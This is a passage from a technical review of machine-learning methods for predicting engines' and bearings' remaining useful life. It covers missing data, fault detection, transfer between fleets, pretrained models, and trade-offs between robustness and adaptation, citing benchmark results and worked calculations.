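Models can tolerate losing a surprising share of their readings if the losses are random. In *Physically-Constrained Mamba-SDE for Remaining Useful Life Prediction under Irregular Observations*, Zhuang, Shu and colleagues (2026) deleted 50%, 70% and 90% of readings from C-MAPSS, removed some continuous stretches, and slightly shifted the recorded times. Their network receives a marker showing whether each reading arrived, so it does not treat missing values as zeros. During a gap, it keeps its last internal estimate, and a built-in term pushes the engine's estimated health downward.

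On FD001, its RMSE rose only from 16.68 cycles with half the readings missing to 19.43 with 90% missing. The RMSE of an LSTM that filled the gaps by interpolation rose from 24.13 to 38.50. An RMSE of 38.50 is slightly worse than guessing the midpoint for every engine would give if true remaining useful lives were spread evenly between 0 and 125 cycles.

Losing 90% of readings may still leave enough to follow slow wear, because each sensor loses different ones. An engine with 14 sensors would still supply about 42 readings over 30 cycles. Gaps that affect every sensor at once are harder to handle. On N-CMAPSS, the network's error was 7.37 cycles in the basic setting, 8.39 with longer gaps, and 19.07 with more frequent gaps. The downward push would also mislead a planner if a mechanic repaired the engine during a gap.

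Simple replacement values can work when less data is missing. Akbari Pour, Bijarchi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward accurate RUL and SoH estimation using reinforced graph-based physics-informed neural networks*, deleted up to 10% of C-MAPSS data, either as scattered values or as whole sensor channels. Filling the gaps with each sensor's training average worked better than interpolation or zeros and kept RMSE below 20 cycles, compared with 10.77 to 12.38 on complete data. Performance fell more on the FD002 and FD004 subsets, where an average over six operating conditions may not match any actual flight.

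The software first has to detect that a sensor is faulty. In one test, Brandt and colleagues assumed perfect detection and replaced the faulty sensor's readings with their average from the training data. A transformer trained with randomly missing sensors then had an average error only 3.4% higher than its error on clean data.

Real detectors can miss most faulty records. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) includes a test on simulated turbofans of a detector that uses models to predict each sensor's reading from the others. The detector raised an alarm for 36.9% of the faulty records and picked the right sensor in 89.4% of those alarms, so it found the right sensor in about a third of all faulty records. It missed small errors more often, including the first stages of a drift. Small errors may do less harm to a prediction, but a slow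 drift can be mistaken for wear.

### A fault missing from the training data

No model stayed accurate on FD003, where some engines have worn fans. The AHSMM had the lowest RMSE, 81.88 cycles, which is too large for booking a hangar slot 45 cycles away. The BiLSTM's RMSE was one cycle higher, a negligible difference because each model's error varied between engines with a standard deviation of about 50 cycles.

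The AHSMM appears more robust in its coverage, which was 0.82 compared with the BiLSTM's 0.72, partly because its intervals were wider. Its weighted spread almost quadrupled, though that measure also rises when engines last longer, as some of these did. Its predictions improved whenever an engine changed damage state and the model rescaled its forecast. The BiLSTM cannot rescale, and it still predicted remaining life for one long-lived engine when that engine failed.

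These long lifetimes make it harder to tell what caused the errors. The models were tested on an unfamiliar fault and unfamiliar lifetimes at the same time, and the published averages combine engines with fan wear and engines with compressor wear. Separate results for each fault would show how much of the error came from the engines with fan wear.

The BiLSTM's published CRPS, the score for a whole predicted distribution, is hard to believe on FD003 and is not good evidence that the model's uncertainty estimates stayed reliable under the new fault. Salinas-Camus and colleagues report that the CRPS went from 14.76 on familiar engines to 14.72 on FD003, although the RMSE more than doubled to 83. For a Gaussian forecast centred e cycles from the truth, the CRPS is lowest when the stated standard deviation is about 1.2e, and even then it is about 0.6e. A score of 14.72 therefore implies an average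 absolute error of at most 25 cycles. For the RMSE to be 83 as well, almost all of the error would have to come from about one prediction in eleven. The AHSMM had nearly the same RMSE and a CRPS of 46.26.

A fault can also be present in the training data without a label, which is an easier problem. *Prognostics of Multisensor Systems with Unknown and Unlabeled Failure Modes* (2026) describes a model that infers the number of fault modes from the data. When trained on FD003, it found three modes instead of two because it split compressor wear into minor and severe forms. Merging those two groups gave the correct answer. This method could help an airline with poor maintenance records, but it can't prepare a model for a fault that none of the airline's engines has had.

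### Detecting unfamiliar data

Out-of-distribution detection checks whether new readings resemble the training data. If they do not, the software can withhold its prediction. Zhou and colleagues designed a bearing diagnosis system that predicts only when the estimated risk is tolerable and otherwise refers the case to a human expert. They report high accuracy on irrelevant data and good performance on sensor faults and unknown bearing faults.

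Their system relies on the model's own uncertainty, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) cites a study of bearings in which ensembles often detected unfamiliar data well. But in the benchmark on N-CMAPSS, every method, including an ensemble, gave slightly lower uncertainty for the three unfamiliar engines. A separate check on the readings doesn't depend on a model that may be confidently wrong.

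Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025), in *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, built such a check for the valves of a rocket engine. It uses conformal anomaly detection, which compares new data with a calibration set of familiar data. Each window of readings gets a strangeness score, such as the error of a network that tries to reproduce it. With n calibration windows,

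p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score + 1) / (n + 1).

If four of 999 calibration windows have scores at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the software flags every window with p of 0.01 or less, it will flag a familiar window at most 1% of the time, provided the new and calibration windows are exchangeable.

Even 1% is too many if each flight contains 1,000 windows, since that means about ten false flags per flight. The team therefore added a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which raises an alarm only when evidence builds up:

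S_new = max(0, S_old + a − k).

In a simple version, a is 1 for a flagged window and 0 otherwise. With k = 0.25 and an alarm at S = 2, a single flag raises the sum to 0.75, and three normal windows bring it back to zero. Three flags in a row raise it to 2.25 and set off the alarm. Waiting for repeated flags delays the alarm slightly, which matters more in a rocket engine than in a maintenance plan. The team tested its system only on simulated valves and considers it a first step.

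Related detectors show how hard it is to keep both misses and false alarms low. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) reports that its detector caught at least 72.5% of anomalous windows on each subset and correctly classified more than 96% of normal ones. Only about 1% of windows were anomalous, so at those minimum rates, 10,000 windows would produce about 73 correct alarms and 396 false ones.

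*HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) gives the trade-off for small chips in drone blades:

| Share of damage detected | False-alarm rate, best method | False-alarm rate, LSTM autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.4% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 46.0% | 85.5% |
| 95% | 69.4% | 94.4% |

The paper also reports that, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best method detected 93.0% of cases with 10% blade damage and 81.2% of cases with 5% damage. These figures are hard to reconcile with the table, which is the safer guide for planning.

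Both papers test for departures from healthy operation. An airline protecting an RUL model needs a slightly different detector that treats worn compressors as familiar if the model's training data included them. Otherwise the detector would reject every engine that had started to wear, just when the prediction became useful. The detector would also have to handle new routes, which can make a healthy engine's readings look unusual.

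No detector can flag a fault that barely changes the sensor readings. The fan wear for which Henry and colleagues' fuzzy tree gave wrong results is a likely example. Checking the cruise averages that the tree used might well have revealed nothing unusual.

### Whether the model should keep predicting

The case for continuing is that a poor prediction can still contain some information. On the engines with worn fans, the fuzzy tree's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with true remaining useful life. They mostly fell as the engines wore out, even though they were far too high. A planner could use this trend to decide which engine to inspect first. But Henry and colleagues point out that deciding to remove an engine requires accurate numbers as well as the right order.

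Stopping also creates extra inspections, and how many depends on the false-alarm rate. Suppose an airline checks 1,000 engines, ten of which have an unfamiliar fault, using a detector that matches the best drone method's false-alarm rate at 80% detection. It would flag eight of the ten faulty engines and about 202 of the other 990, so mechanics would inspect about 26 engines for each fault they found. That many inspections is worthwhile if a missed fault could shut down an engine in flight, but may not be for a conveyor bearing that costs little to replace after it fails.

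The best response also depends on what is wrong. If the software detects that one temperature sensor has failed, it can reasonably replace the reading and keep predicting, as long as engineers have tested the model with that sensor missing and widened its prediction intervals to match. If several sensors show a pattern that matches no known fault, the Delft results suggest that the RUL estimate could be wrong by 80 cycles or more. The software should then withdraw the estimate and alert an engineer to the unfamiliar readings. The engineer needs the alert because an unfamiliar pattern is itself a reason to inspect the engine.

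This works only if the airline has another way to check its aircraft. If regular inspections continue, mechanics can rely on them until someone explains the readings. If the airline has cancelled those inspections because of the model, it needs a plan to restore them at short notice, with enough mechanics and hangar space to handle false alarms as well as real ones.

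## Whether a model can be moved to other machines

An airline that takes over another carrier's engines can adapt its remaining-useful-life (RUL) model to them before relying on it, but those engines may never have failed. Transfer methods try to compensate with failure data from machines the airline already knows (the source) and whatever readings the new machines (the target) can supply. In *A Survey on Deep Industrial Transfer Learning in Fault Prognostics*, Maschler (2023) hoped that such methods would spare engineers the effort of refitting a model to every machine, which he considered a major obstacle to using these models in industry.

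### Five kinds of move

The table lists five moves, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Move | What usually changes |
|---|---|
| To another unit of the same type | Small differences in manufacture and past use |
| To another operating condition | Speed, load, altitude or route |
| To another type of machine | Size, geometry, and the type and position of sensors |
| From a simulation to a laboratory rig | Noise, and any physics that the simulator leaves out |
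| From a laboratory rig to the field | Natural damage instead of artificial damage, varying loads, repairs |

Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested one model on two of these moves in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, using ten public bearing vibration data sets. When they withheld a single operating condition from training, the model diagnosed more than 80% of samples correctly in 17 of 26 tests. When they withheld a whole data set, and so a whole test rig, accuracy fell to between 20% and 63%. Guessing among the five possible answers would give 20%.

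Engineers can't assume that a model will work just because new operating conditions fall inside its training range. The lowest score, 54%, came from a condition whose speed and load both lay between those of other conditions on the same rig that the model had trained on. The paper attributes the weaker results on new conditions to speeds and loads beyond the training range, but that explanation fits only some cases.

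Fink and colleagues note that realistic models of degradation are scarce, so most studies of transfer from simulation to real machines simulate only healthy machines. One alternative is to add simulated faults to real healthy signals, which keeps the real noise and operating conditions. They found few systematic studies of how large a gap between simulation and reality each method can tolerate. Transfer from the laboratory to the field is hard to measure because testing it requires recorded field failures.

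### What each method needs from the new machine

| Method | Data needed from the new machines | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalization | None | The source machines vary enough to cover the new ones |
| Alignment | Unlabelled readings | Matching the two sets of readings also matches their states of health |
| Meta-learning | A few labelled examples | The new machine resembles the small tasks used in training |
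| Fine-tuning | Labelled examples, which for RUL means failures | Features learned on the source are still useful |

Fine-tuning is the simplest of these. Engineers train a network on the source machines, then continue training it on labelled examples from the target. They often adjust only the last layers, which takes less data. An airline whose new engines have never failed has no RUL labels, so it can't use this method.

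Fine-tuning can also make predictions worse. *Domain Adaptation via Alignment of Operation Profile for Remaining Useful Lifetime Prediction* (Nejjar, Geissmann and colleagues, 2023) cites an early turbofan study in which this happened when the source engines flew under several operating conditions and the target engines under one. Maschler calls this negative transfer, meaning that a model does worse with the source data than it would without them.

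Baraldi and Zio's train-door example used alignment, the usual form of domain adaptation. Training makes the features of the two fleets look alike, in the hope that a rule learned from source failures will then apply to both. One measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For features s₁ to sₙ from the source and t₁ to tₘ from the target,

MMD² = ‖ (1/n) Σ φ(sᵢ) − (1/m) Σ φ(tⱼ) ‖²,

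where φ converts each feature into a longer list of numbers. If φ left the features unchanged, the formula would compare only averages, and a fleet with features of 40 and 60 would look identical to one with two features of 50. Engineers therefore choose a φ that also captures the spread and shape of the distribution, for example through a Gaussian kernel. The training loss is the RUL error on the source plus a weight times MMD².

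Adversarial alignment replaces the formula with a second network, the discriminator, which learns to identify which fleet a feature came from. The first network learns to predict RUL while making that identification as hard as possible. To do this, the software reverses the sign of the discriminator's training signal before passing it back to the first network. According to *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, this method can handle more complicated differences than MMD. But training is less stable, and the network may align some features while ignoring important signs of wear.

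Domain generalization uses no target data. Engineers train a model on several source fleets and favour features that work on all of them, hoping they will also work on the next one. The evidence from bearings is discouraging. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on unseen operating conditions, in which ordinary training averaged 71.2% accuracy. The best of seven specialized methods reached 72.2%, and the worst reached 57.0%.

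Meta-learning prepares a network to learn quickly from a few examples. In the most common version, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), engineers divide the source data into many small tasks, such as predicting RUL for one engine from a handful of its labelled readings. For each task, the software starts from shared parameters θ and takes a training step,

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ),

where L is the error on the handful of examples and α is the step size. It then adjusts θ so that θ′ does better on other readings from the same task. After many tasks, θ should be a good starting point for a new engine. Fink and colleagues warn that it may adapt poorly if the new engine is unlike the training tasks. They also cite a study of two bearing data sets in which a simpler approach, comparing each new sample with the labelled ones, beat MAML.

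### When the new engines are all healthy

Alignment assumes that the data from both fleets cover a similar mix of healthy and worn engines, but new fleets often have only healthy ones. Suppose a network reduces each reading to one feature, which is 0 for a healthy engine and 10 for a worn one. If half the source fleet's readings come from worn engines, the feature averages 5 there and 0 in a target fleet where every engine is healthy.

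Alignment trains the network to remove this gap as if it were a difference between the fleets. The network can do so by representing healthy new engines as half worn, or worn source engines as healthier than they are. Either change reduces the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) but makes the predictions worse.

One remedy is to divide each engine's life into a healthy stage and a degrading stage, and align the healthy stages of the two fleets. This method assumes that wear will move the features in the same direction in both fleets. An airline can't check this assumption until some of its new engines start to wear.

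In 2023, Nejjar and colleagues addressed a similar mismatch, caused by differences between flights. Suppose a healthy engine's temperature feature is 20 in climb and 10 in cruise. A fleet that spends half its time climbing and the rest cruising averages 15, and one that spends a fifth of its time climbing averages 12, although the engines are in the same condition. Ordinary alignment would try to remove this difference. Nejjar and colleagues used separate discriminators for climbing, steady and descending flight, so the network compared climb data only with other climb data.

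They tested this on 15 simulated engines from N-CMAPSS, five each on short, medium and long flights. The table gives the RMSE.

| Transfer | No adaptation | MMD | Ordinary adversarial | Adversarial by flight phase | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short to long flights | 7.34 | 4.76 | 4.38 | 3.90 | 2.17 |
| Short to medium flights | 4.59 | 4.40 | 4.07 | 3.71 | 3.16 |
| Medium to long flights | 2.63 | 2.64 | 2.75 | 2.66 | 2.17 |

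Adaptation helped most where the fleets differed most, and made no clear difference for transfers between medium and long flights. Matching by flight phase seems to help slightly more than ordinary adversarial training, but on the transfer from short to long flights its advantage was smaller than the variation between training runs. Even the best adapted model on that transfer had nearly twice the error of a model trained on long flights.

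The study did not test a target with only healthy data, because the network trained on unlabelled target readings all the way to failure. Matching by flight phase would not solve that problem either, since a source that includes worn engines would still differ from a healthy target within each phase. The task was also easier than a planner's. Nejjar and colleagues assumed that the start of each fault was known, and trained the network to predict what share of the time from then to failure was left. To convert that share into flights, a planner would need to know how long the whole period will last.

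### Turbofan errors before and after adaptation

*Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* compares eight adaptation methods on all twelve transfers between the C-MAPSS subsets. The table shows RMSE in cycles for four of the methods on six of the transfers. DDC uses MMD, and the other three are adversarial. DANN is the basic version, ConsDANN adds a consistency penalty designed for targets with few worn engines, and CADA adds a term that preserves target-specific information.

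| Transfer | What changes | No adaptation | DDC | DANN | ConsDANN | CADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 to FD002 | Operating conditions | 17.20 | 16.02 | 21.96 | 17.92 | 22.95 |
| FD004 to FD003 | Operating conditions | 19.40 | 19.00 | 21.19 | 25.80 | 19.77 |
| FD001 to FD003 | Fault modes | 51.49 | 34.92 | 27.79 | 20.85 | 19.41 |
| FD003 to FD001 | Fault modes | 60.82 | 25.16 | 43.34 | 22.92 | 22.45 |
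| FD004 to FD002 | Fault modes | 40.53 | 25.50 | 23.40 | 21.19 | 34.41 |
| FD001 to FD004 | Both | 41.04 | 27.35 | 30.18 | 22.83 | 18.61 |
| Average of all twelve | | 36.41 | 22.89 | 26.71 | 22.06 | 21.90 |
| Worst of all twelve | | 60.82 | 34.92 | 43.34 | 26.19 | 34.41 |

CADA, the best method, cut the error by 40% on average. Almost all of this gain came from the eight transfers in which the fault modes changed, where the unadapted network had an average error of 44.9 cycles and CADA's was 22.8. In the four transfers that changed only the operating conditions, the unadapted network's average error was 19.4 cycles and CADA's was slightly higher at 20.2.

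An unfamiliar fault can't be the whole explanation, though. FD003 includes compressor wear, the only fault in FD001, yet the move from FD003 to FD001 had the largest error without adaptation. The NASA score for that move averaged 35,936 per engine, so at least one prediction was off by more than 100 cycles. Some FD003 engines last unusually long, so the network may have learned to predict long lives.

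No method was best on both datasets. CADA had the lowest average error on C-MAPSS but ranked sixth of the eight methods on three subsets of N-CMAPSS. ConsDANN had the lowest average error on those subsets, at 15.75 cycles compared with 23.98 without adaptation. All eight methods did worse than no adaptation when moving from DS01 to DS03, and HoMM raised the average error on C-MAPSS from 36.41 to 40.95 cycles.

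These figures can be compared with each other because every method used the same network design, each result is an average of five runs, and the researchers chose settings using only the error on source engines. Earlier studies are harder to compare. Maschler describes one that tuned its settings separately for each transfer. Scoring also differs, since the Delft group's test of the transfer from FD001 to FD003 covered each engine's whole life.

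The benchmark's main omission is a network trained on the target's own failures. Hossain and colleagues trained an LSTM on FD001 and reported an RMSE of 12.93 cycles on that subset. CADA's errors after moving to FD001 were between 16.30 and 29.81. The networks differ, so this is only a rough sign that adaptation is less accurate than training on the target's own failures.

### Large pretrained models

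Surveys from 2023 and 2024 described the hope that one foundation model could replace separate models for each machine. Zou and colleagues tested this idea directly for bearings. Their model combines vibration signals, images of the signals' frequencies, and text describing the bearing and its operating conditions, and processes them with a language model of about three billion parameters.

The model's headline accuracy of 99.4% comes from merging all ten data sets and splitting the samples at random, so the model had trained on every rig in the test. The table shows the results of testing it on a data set after training it only on the other nine. For the last column, the model also received five labelled samples per fault for each of up to three operating conditions.

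| Data set withheld | Correct fault, no target data | Healthy or faulty, no target data | Correct fault, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| XJTU | 20% | 68% | 96% |
| HUST | 28% | 76% | 57% |
| PU | 41% | 63% | 82% |
| IMS | 44% | 69% | 75% |
| SQV | 63% | 86% | 99% |
| Average of all ten | 40% | 73% | 80% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the model can't reliably diagnose faults on a new machine without data from that machine, but can still partly distinguish healthy bearings from faulty ones. Even that partial ability is doubtful, because about 71% of the samples in their merged test set were faulty. Always answering "faulty" would therefore score about 71% on that set, close to the model's 73% average on new machines.

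The gains from five samples are large, but the test favoured the model. The researchers drew the labelled samples from the same data they tested on, so both could include recordings of the same bearing. They compared the results with those of UniFault, another pretrained model, using published figures and some estimates. They did not report how a small model would perform with the same few samples, so the benefit of pretraining is unclear.

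Small models did better in a fairer comparison. Wen and Chen (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, divided the 100 training engines in FD001 into five groups and held out each group in turn. The models had to give higher scores to readings from an engine's last 30 cycles than to earlier ones. A small autoencoder, trained on 512 windows of earlier readings from the other engines, scored the late reading higher in 95.7% of random pairs of one late and one earlier reading. The figure was 73.1% for MOMENT, a general model pretrained on many kinds of time series, although its file was about 10,000 times larger. A classical method also did better than MOMENT on pump sounds, by 69.4% to 55.0%. Fine-tuning MOMENT, which Wen and Chen did not do, might have narrowed the gap.

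The best result for pretraining comes from field data. In *Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, El-Ghoussani, De Vita and colleagues (2026) fed sensor readings from two types of Nokia device into Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model. They left Chronos-2 unchanged and trained a small network to estimate remaining useful life from its features. The average error was 44 days for the first device type and 64 for the second, compared with 88 and 95 for the best models trained from scratch.

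This is good evidence that pretrained features can help when labels are plentiful, since the first device type alone had 297,345 labelled samples. It doesn't show whether they help on new machines, because El-Ghoussani and colleagues trained a separate network for each device type and split the data by date. The same devices could therefore appear in both training and testing, and a training sample and a test sample could precede the same failure.

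### How to test a transfer honestly

The gap between 99.4% and 40% for the same bearing model is the best argument for holding out whole machines. A random split measures how well a model performs on machines in its training data. To support a claim about a new fleet, engineers should hold out the whole fleet. They should also calculate the margin of error by resampling whole machines. Wen and Chen did this for engines and found that MOMENT's ranking score was 19 to 26 percentage points below the autoencoder's.

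Researchers should use the target's failure labels only to compute the final score. Nejjar and colleagues searched for the best settings on the short-to-long transfer, then reused them on the other two transfers. If that search used prediction errors on the target engines, the short-to-long result overstates how well the method would work for an airline with no failure records, which could not repeat the search. Choosing settings by source error avoids this problem, but the best settings for the source may not suit the target. With failure records from three fleets, engineers could tune a method on transfers between two of them and test it on the third.

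Data preparation should also be the same for every method. Cheng and Miao published a file marking the cruise periods in N-CMAPSS, partly so that later transfer studies could start from the same readings.

Researchers should report the error on the worst target as well as the average. On C-MAPSS, CADA and ConsDANN had almost the same average error, but CADA's error on its worst transfer was 34.41 cycles and ConsDANN's was 26.19. If an airline moves its model to one fleet and the error there is high, low errors on the eleven other transfers don't help it, so ConsDANN would probably be the safer choice on these results.

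Finally, researchers should test whether the transfer helped by comparing the adapted model with the unadapted one and with a local model trained only on data from the target. They can repeat the second comparison with one, two, five and ten failures from the target to find out when an airline should switch to a local model. The local model should be one that suits small data sets, such as the AHSMM, which the Delft group trained on only two failures. If the new fleet has had no failures, engineers cannot train a local RUL model, but they can still train a small fault detector on the fleet's healthy readings. An adapted RUL model that gives no better warning than this detector is not worth the extra risk.

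## Where the properties conflict

Making a model robust usually means training it to ignore variation such as noise or sensor drift. Moving it to another fleet means training it to ignore differences between the fleets. Either kind of training can make the model miss faults, because variation that is harmless in one fleet may be a sign of a fault in another.

Suppose an airline's temperature sensors often drift by up to 5 degrees, so it trains a network to ignore offsets of that size. This does little harm on its current engines, where the usual fault is compressor wear, because that also changes the pressure readings. The airline then buys engines whose usual fault is turbine wear, which first appears as a 4-degree rise in exhaust temperature. The network now misses this early sign because it was trained to ignore sensor drift of the same size.

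### When one fleet has more worn engines

The conflict is easiest to calculate for alignment, which makes features from a source fleet and a target fleet look the same. Suppose a classifier labels records as early-life or late-life. Half of the source records are late-life, compared with only a tenth of the target records, perhaps because the target engines are newer.

In a sample of 1,000 records from each fleet, a classifier that is always right on the source flags 500 source records as late-life. If the aligned features have identical distributions in both fleets, it also flags 500 target records. Only 100 target records are late-life, so at least 400 of the 1,000 get the wrong label. If the classifier also misses all 100 late-life records, the error rate rises from 40% to 60%.

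Any other classifier has the same problem. If it flags a share q of the records in each fleet, its error is at least |q − 0.5| on the source and at least |q − 0.1| on the target. Whatever q is, the two errors add up to at least 0.4. Training reduces the source error, so most of the total ends up on the target, where the airline has no labels and can't measure it.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a more general limit for two-class problems. They measured differences with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the distance between the label shares, d_labels, is at least as large as the distance between the features, d_features, then

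source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_labels − d_features)².

For shares of 0.5 and 0.1, d_labels is about 0.38, so with identical features the errors must add up to at least about 0.07. This bound is much weaker than the 0.40 from direct counting, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be the tightest, but it also covers partial alignment. It falls to zero once the features of the two fleets differ by 0.38 or more, so leaving some difference between the fleets can help. The bound also holds if each fleet has its own feature extractor.

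Alignment can fail even when both fleets have the same share of worn engines. In an example from the same paper, source readings run from −1 to 0 and target readings from 1 to 2. In engine terms, the worn engines are those above −0.5 in the source and below 1.5 in the target, so the rule "worn if between −0.5 and 1.5" is right for both fleets. Adding 1 to every source reading and subtracting 1 from every target reading aligns the fleets so that both run from 0 to 1, but the worn engines are then in the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. At every reading, any rule is now wrong for exactly one of the fleets, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

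Zhao and colleagues also trained an adversarial network to recognise handwritten digits from one collection (the source) and adapt to another (the target) with different proportions of each digit. Accuracy on the target peaked in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source kept improving. An airline would want to stop training at the peak but could not find it without target labels.

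*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that combine this kind of alignment with low source error "fundamentally flawed" when label shares differ. One remedy is to correct the shares before alignment. In the example, engineers could give each late-life source record a weight of 0.2 and each early-life record a weight of 1.8, making late-life records a tenth of the weighted source. Perfect alignment would then force no error. An exact correction requires knowing the target share, but a rough estimate from engine ages or inspections still helps. If the engineers guessed 20% instead of the true 10%, the minimum combined error would fall from 0.4 to 0.1.

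Another remedy is to align the source and target data separately for each stage of engine life. Because the target data has no labels, engineers usually use a model trained on the source data to predict the stages. If that model predicts an early stage for worn target engines, the alignment reinforces the mistake. Matching by flight phase, as Nejjar and colleagues did, does not require predicted stages, but it also does not correct for different amounts of wear.

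Despite this theory, alignment usually reduced errors in the turbofan benchmark, probably because the simulated fleets all run to failure and so have fairly similar shares of late-life readings. The main exception was the move from DS01 to DS03, where the unadapted network had an RMSE of 9.40 cycles and the adapted ones had between 9.94 and 12.20. *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* suggests that the fleets may already have been similar or that the methods may have aligned noise in the target data, but the benchmark did not test which explanation was right.

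### Adapting to wear as if it were normal

Some models keep adapting after they enter service, which creates another conflict. Suppose a detector compares each flight's exhaust temperature with a running baseline and raises an alarm when the difference reaches 3 degrees. After each flight, the software updates the baseline:

new baseline = old baseline + a × (reading − old baseline).

Adaptation is faster when a is larger. The table compares three settings in two situations, ignoring noise. In the first, a healthy engine moves to a route that makes it run 5 degrees hotter. In the second, wear raises the temperature by 0.02 degrees per flight.

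| Baseline | False alarms after the route change | First alarm for wear |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (a = 0) | Every flight | Flight 150 |
| Slow (a = 0.005) | 102 flights | Flight 277 |
| Fast (a = 0.05) | 10 flights | Never |

The fast baseline never raises an alarm for wear because it follows the temperature so closely that the difference between them levels off at 0.02/0.05, or 0.4 degrees. It would also miss a slowly drifting sensor for the same reason. No value of *a* solves the problem, since the software adapts to a rise in temperature without information about its cause.

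Sun and Fink (2025), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, warn that a model that updates itself on unlabelled data as it arrives can learn to treat a fault as normal if a batch contains one. Their method separates control variables, which operators or control systems set, from sensor measurements, which respond to the machine's condition. It adapts to each group differently, assuming that a change in the controls usually means a new operating condition and not a fault. They report substantial improvements over existing adaptation methods at two multiphase flow facilities.

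In the temperature example, this would mean predicting the temperature from the route and throttle setting. A hotter route would raise the expected temperature at once, while wear would still show up as a difference between the measured and expected temperatures. Wear is harder to separate from operating conditions when a control variable responds to it. An engine's control system may add fuel to maintain thrust as the engine deteriorates, so a model that treats fuel flow only as a control could adapt to the deterioration.

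In *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction*, Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues (2026) adapt the alarm threshold instead of the model. The threshold follows gradual changes in the anomaly score but not large jumps. This should keep a sudden fault from raising the threshold, but slow wear could still raise it because wear is also gradual.

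A simple safeguard is to limit how far a baseline can move before an engineer has to explain the change. In the table's wear example, the fast baseline rises by 3 degrees after about 170 flights, so a 3-degree limit would catch the wear only about 20 flights later than a fixed baseline. The route change would also move the baseline past the limit, but the airline would know the reason.

### When robustness helps a model transfer

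Robustness and transferability don't always conflict. If noise is unrelated to the fault in both the original and the new setting, removing it should help in both. Ren, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested this on rotating machinery in *Global–focal Adaptation with Information Separation for Noise-robust Transfer Fault Diagnosis*, adding noise with about six times the power of the vibration signal.

Their network has two feature extractors. One learns features that identify the fault. The other learns features that a classifier cannot use to identify the fault, so this extractor collects noise and peculiarities of the source. A penalty keeps the two sets of features from overlapping. The network also aligns each type of fault separately, with extra weight on the types that are hardest to align. The table shows what each part added when the load on a set of bearings changed from 2 to 3 horsepower.

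| Version of the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial alignment | 81.33% |
| With noise separation | 86.24% |
| With alignment by fault type | 88.01% |
| With both | 90.23% |

Noise separation improved transfer whether or not the network also aligned by fault type. The benefits of the two parts seem to overlap, because the combined gain was 8.9 percentage points, less than the 11.6 points that their separate gains add up to.

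However, robustness to noise without adaptation was not enough when operating conditions changed. On bearings from Paderborn University, three models designed only to handle noise classified 64% to 74% of samples correctly when only the torque changed. When speed rose from 900 to 1,500 revolutions per minute and the radial force also changed, they classified 28% to 34% correctly. Under that harder change, three ordinary transfer methods scored 55% to 62%, and the combined network scored 70%.

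These tests avoid the situations where a conflict is most likely. Every fault type had the same number of samples under each condition, so unequal proportions of faults could not harm alignment. All the transfers were between conditions on one test rig, and the 14 classes in the Paderborn test are 14 individual bearings. The network therefore had to recognise the same damaged bearing under a different load, which is easier than diagnosing a new one. Ren and colleagues did not report results without added noise, so it is unclear how much the noise reduced accuracy.

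Jensen and colleagues offer further evidence that the two properties can support each other. Their network predicts each type of sensor signal from the others, for example vibration from electric current. It can't predict random noise in one sensor from another, so it has to learn what the signals have in common, which is the machine's behaviour. In three industrial case studies, the largest improvements came in the most difficult unfamiliar operating conditions, though the adaptive threshold may account for part of that gain.

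A conflict is likely when harmless variation looks like a fault, when the original and new fleets contain different shares of worn machines, or when a model adapts without information about why its readings changed. Engineers can check for the first problem before deployment by adding small simulated faults to healthy data from the new fleet and comparing how many the model detects before and after they make it more robust.

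### Coverage, readability and filtering

Higher coverage often requires wider, less useful intervals. For example, raising the dropout rate of the Delft group's LSTM improved its coverage but increased its weighted spread by 45%. For an engine that lasts 200 cycles, that is roughly equivalent to widening the interval from 29 to 43 cycles. When the group cut the AHSMM's training data from 64 histories to two, the model's spread fell by 59%, to the equivalent of about 66 cycles, but its coverage also fell, from 0.97 to 0.62.

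However, extra width does not always improve coverage much. The particle filter's spread grew by 150% with two histories, but its coverage only rose from 0.17 to 0.19 because its predictions had become much worse. The best way to ease this conflict is to make the predictions more accurate, since smaller errors need less width to cover.

Whether readability conflicts with accuracy depends on the data. With one sensor, the LSTM's 20,043 parameters gave it no advantage over the more readable models. With the fuzzy tree, which uses many sensors, keeping the component scores meaningful reduced accuracy somewhat. An airline that uses those scores to decide what to inspect might reasonably accept the larger error.

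Filtering out noise can speed up detection or delay it. Suppose a temperature reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Averaging the last n flights reduces this to 2/√n, so engineers can set the alarm threshold at 6/√n degrees, three standard deviations above normal. The table shows when the average would reach that threshold for a slow fault that adds 0.05 degrees per flight and a sudden one that adds 8 degrees.

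| Flights averaged | Alarm threshold (degrees) | Slow fault detected | Sudden fault detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | Flight 120 | Flight 1 |
| 25 | 1.2 | Flight 36 | Flight 4 |
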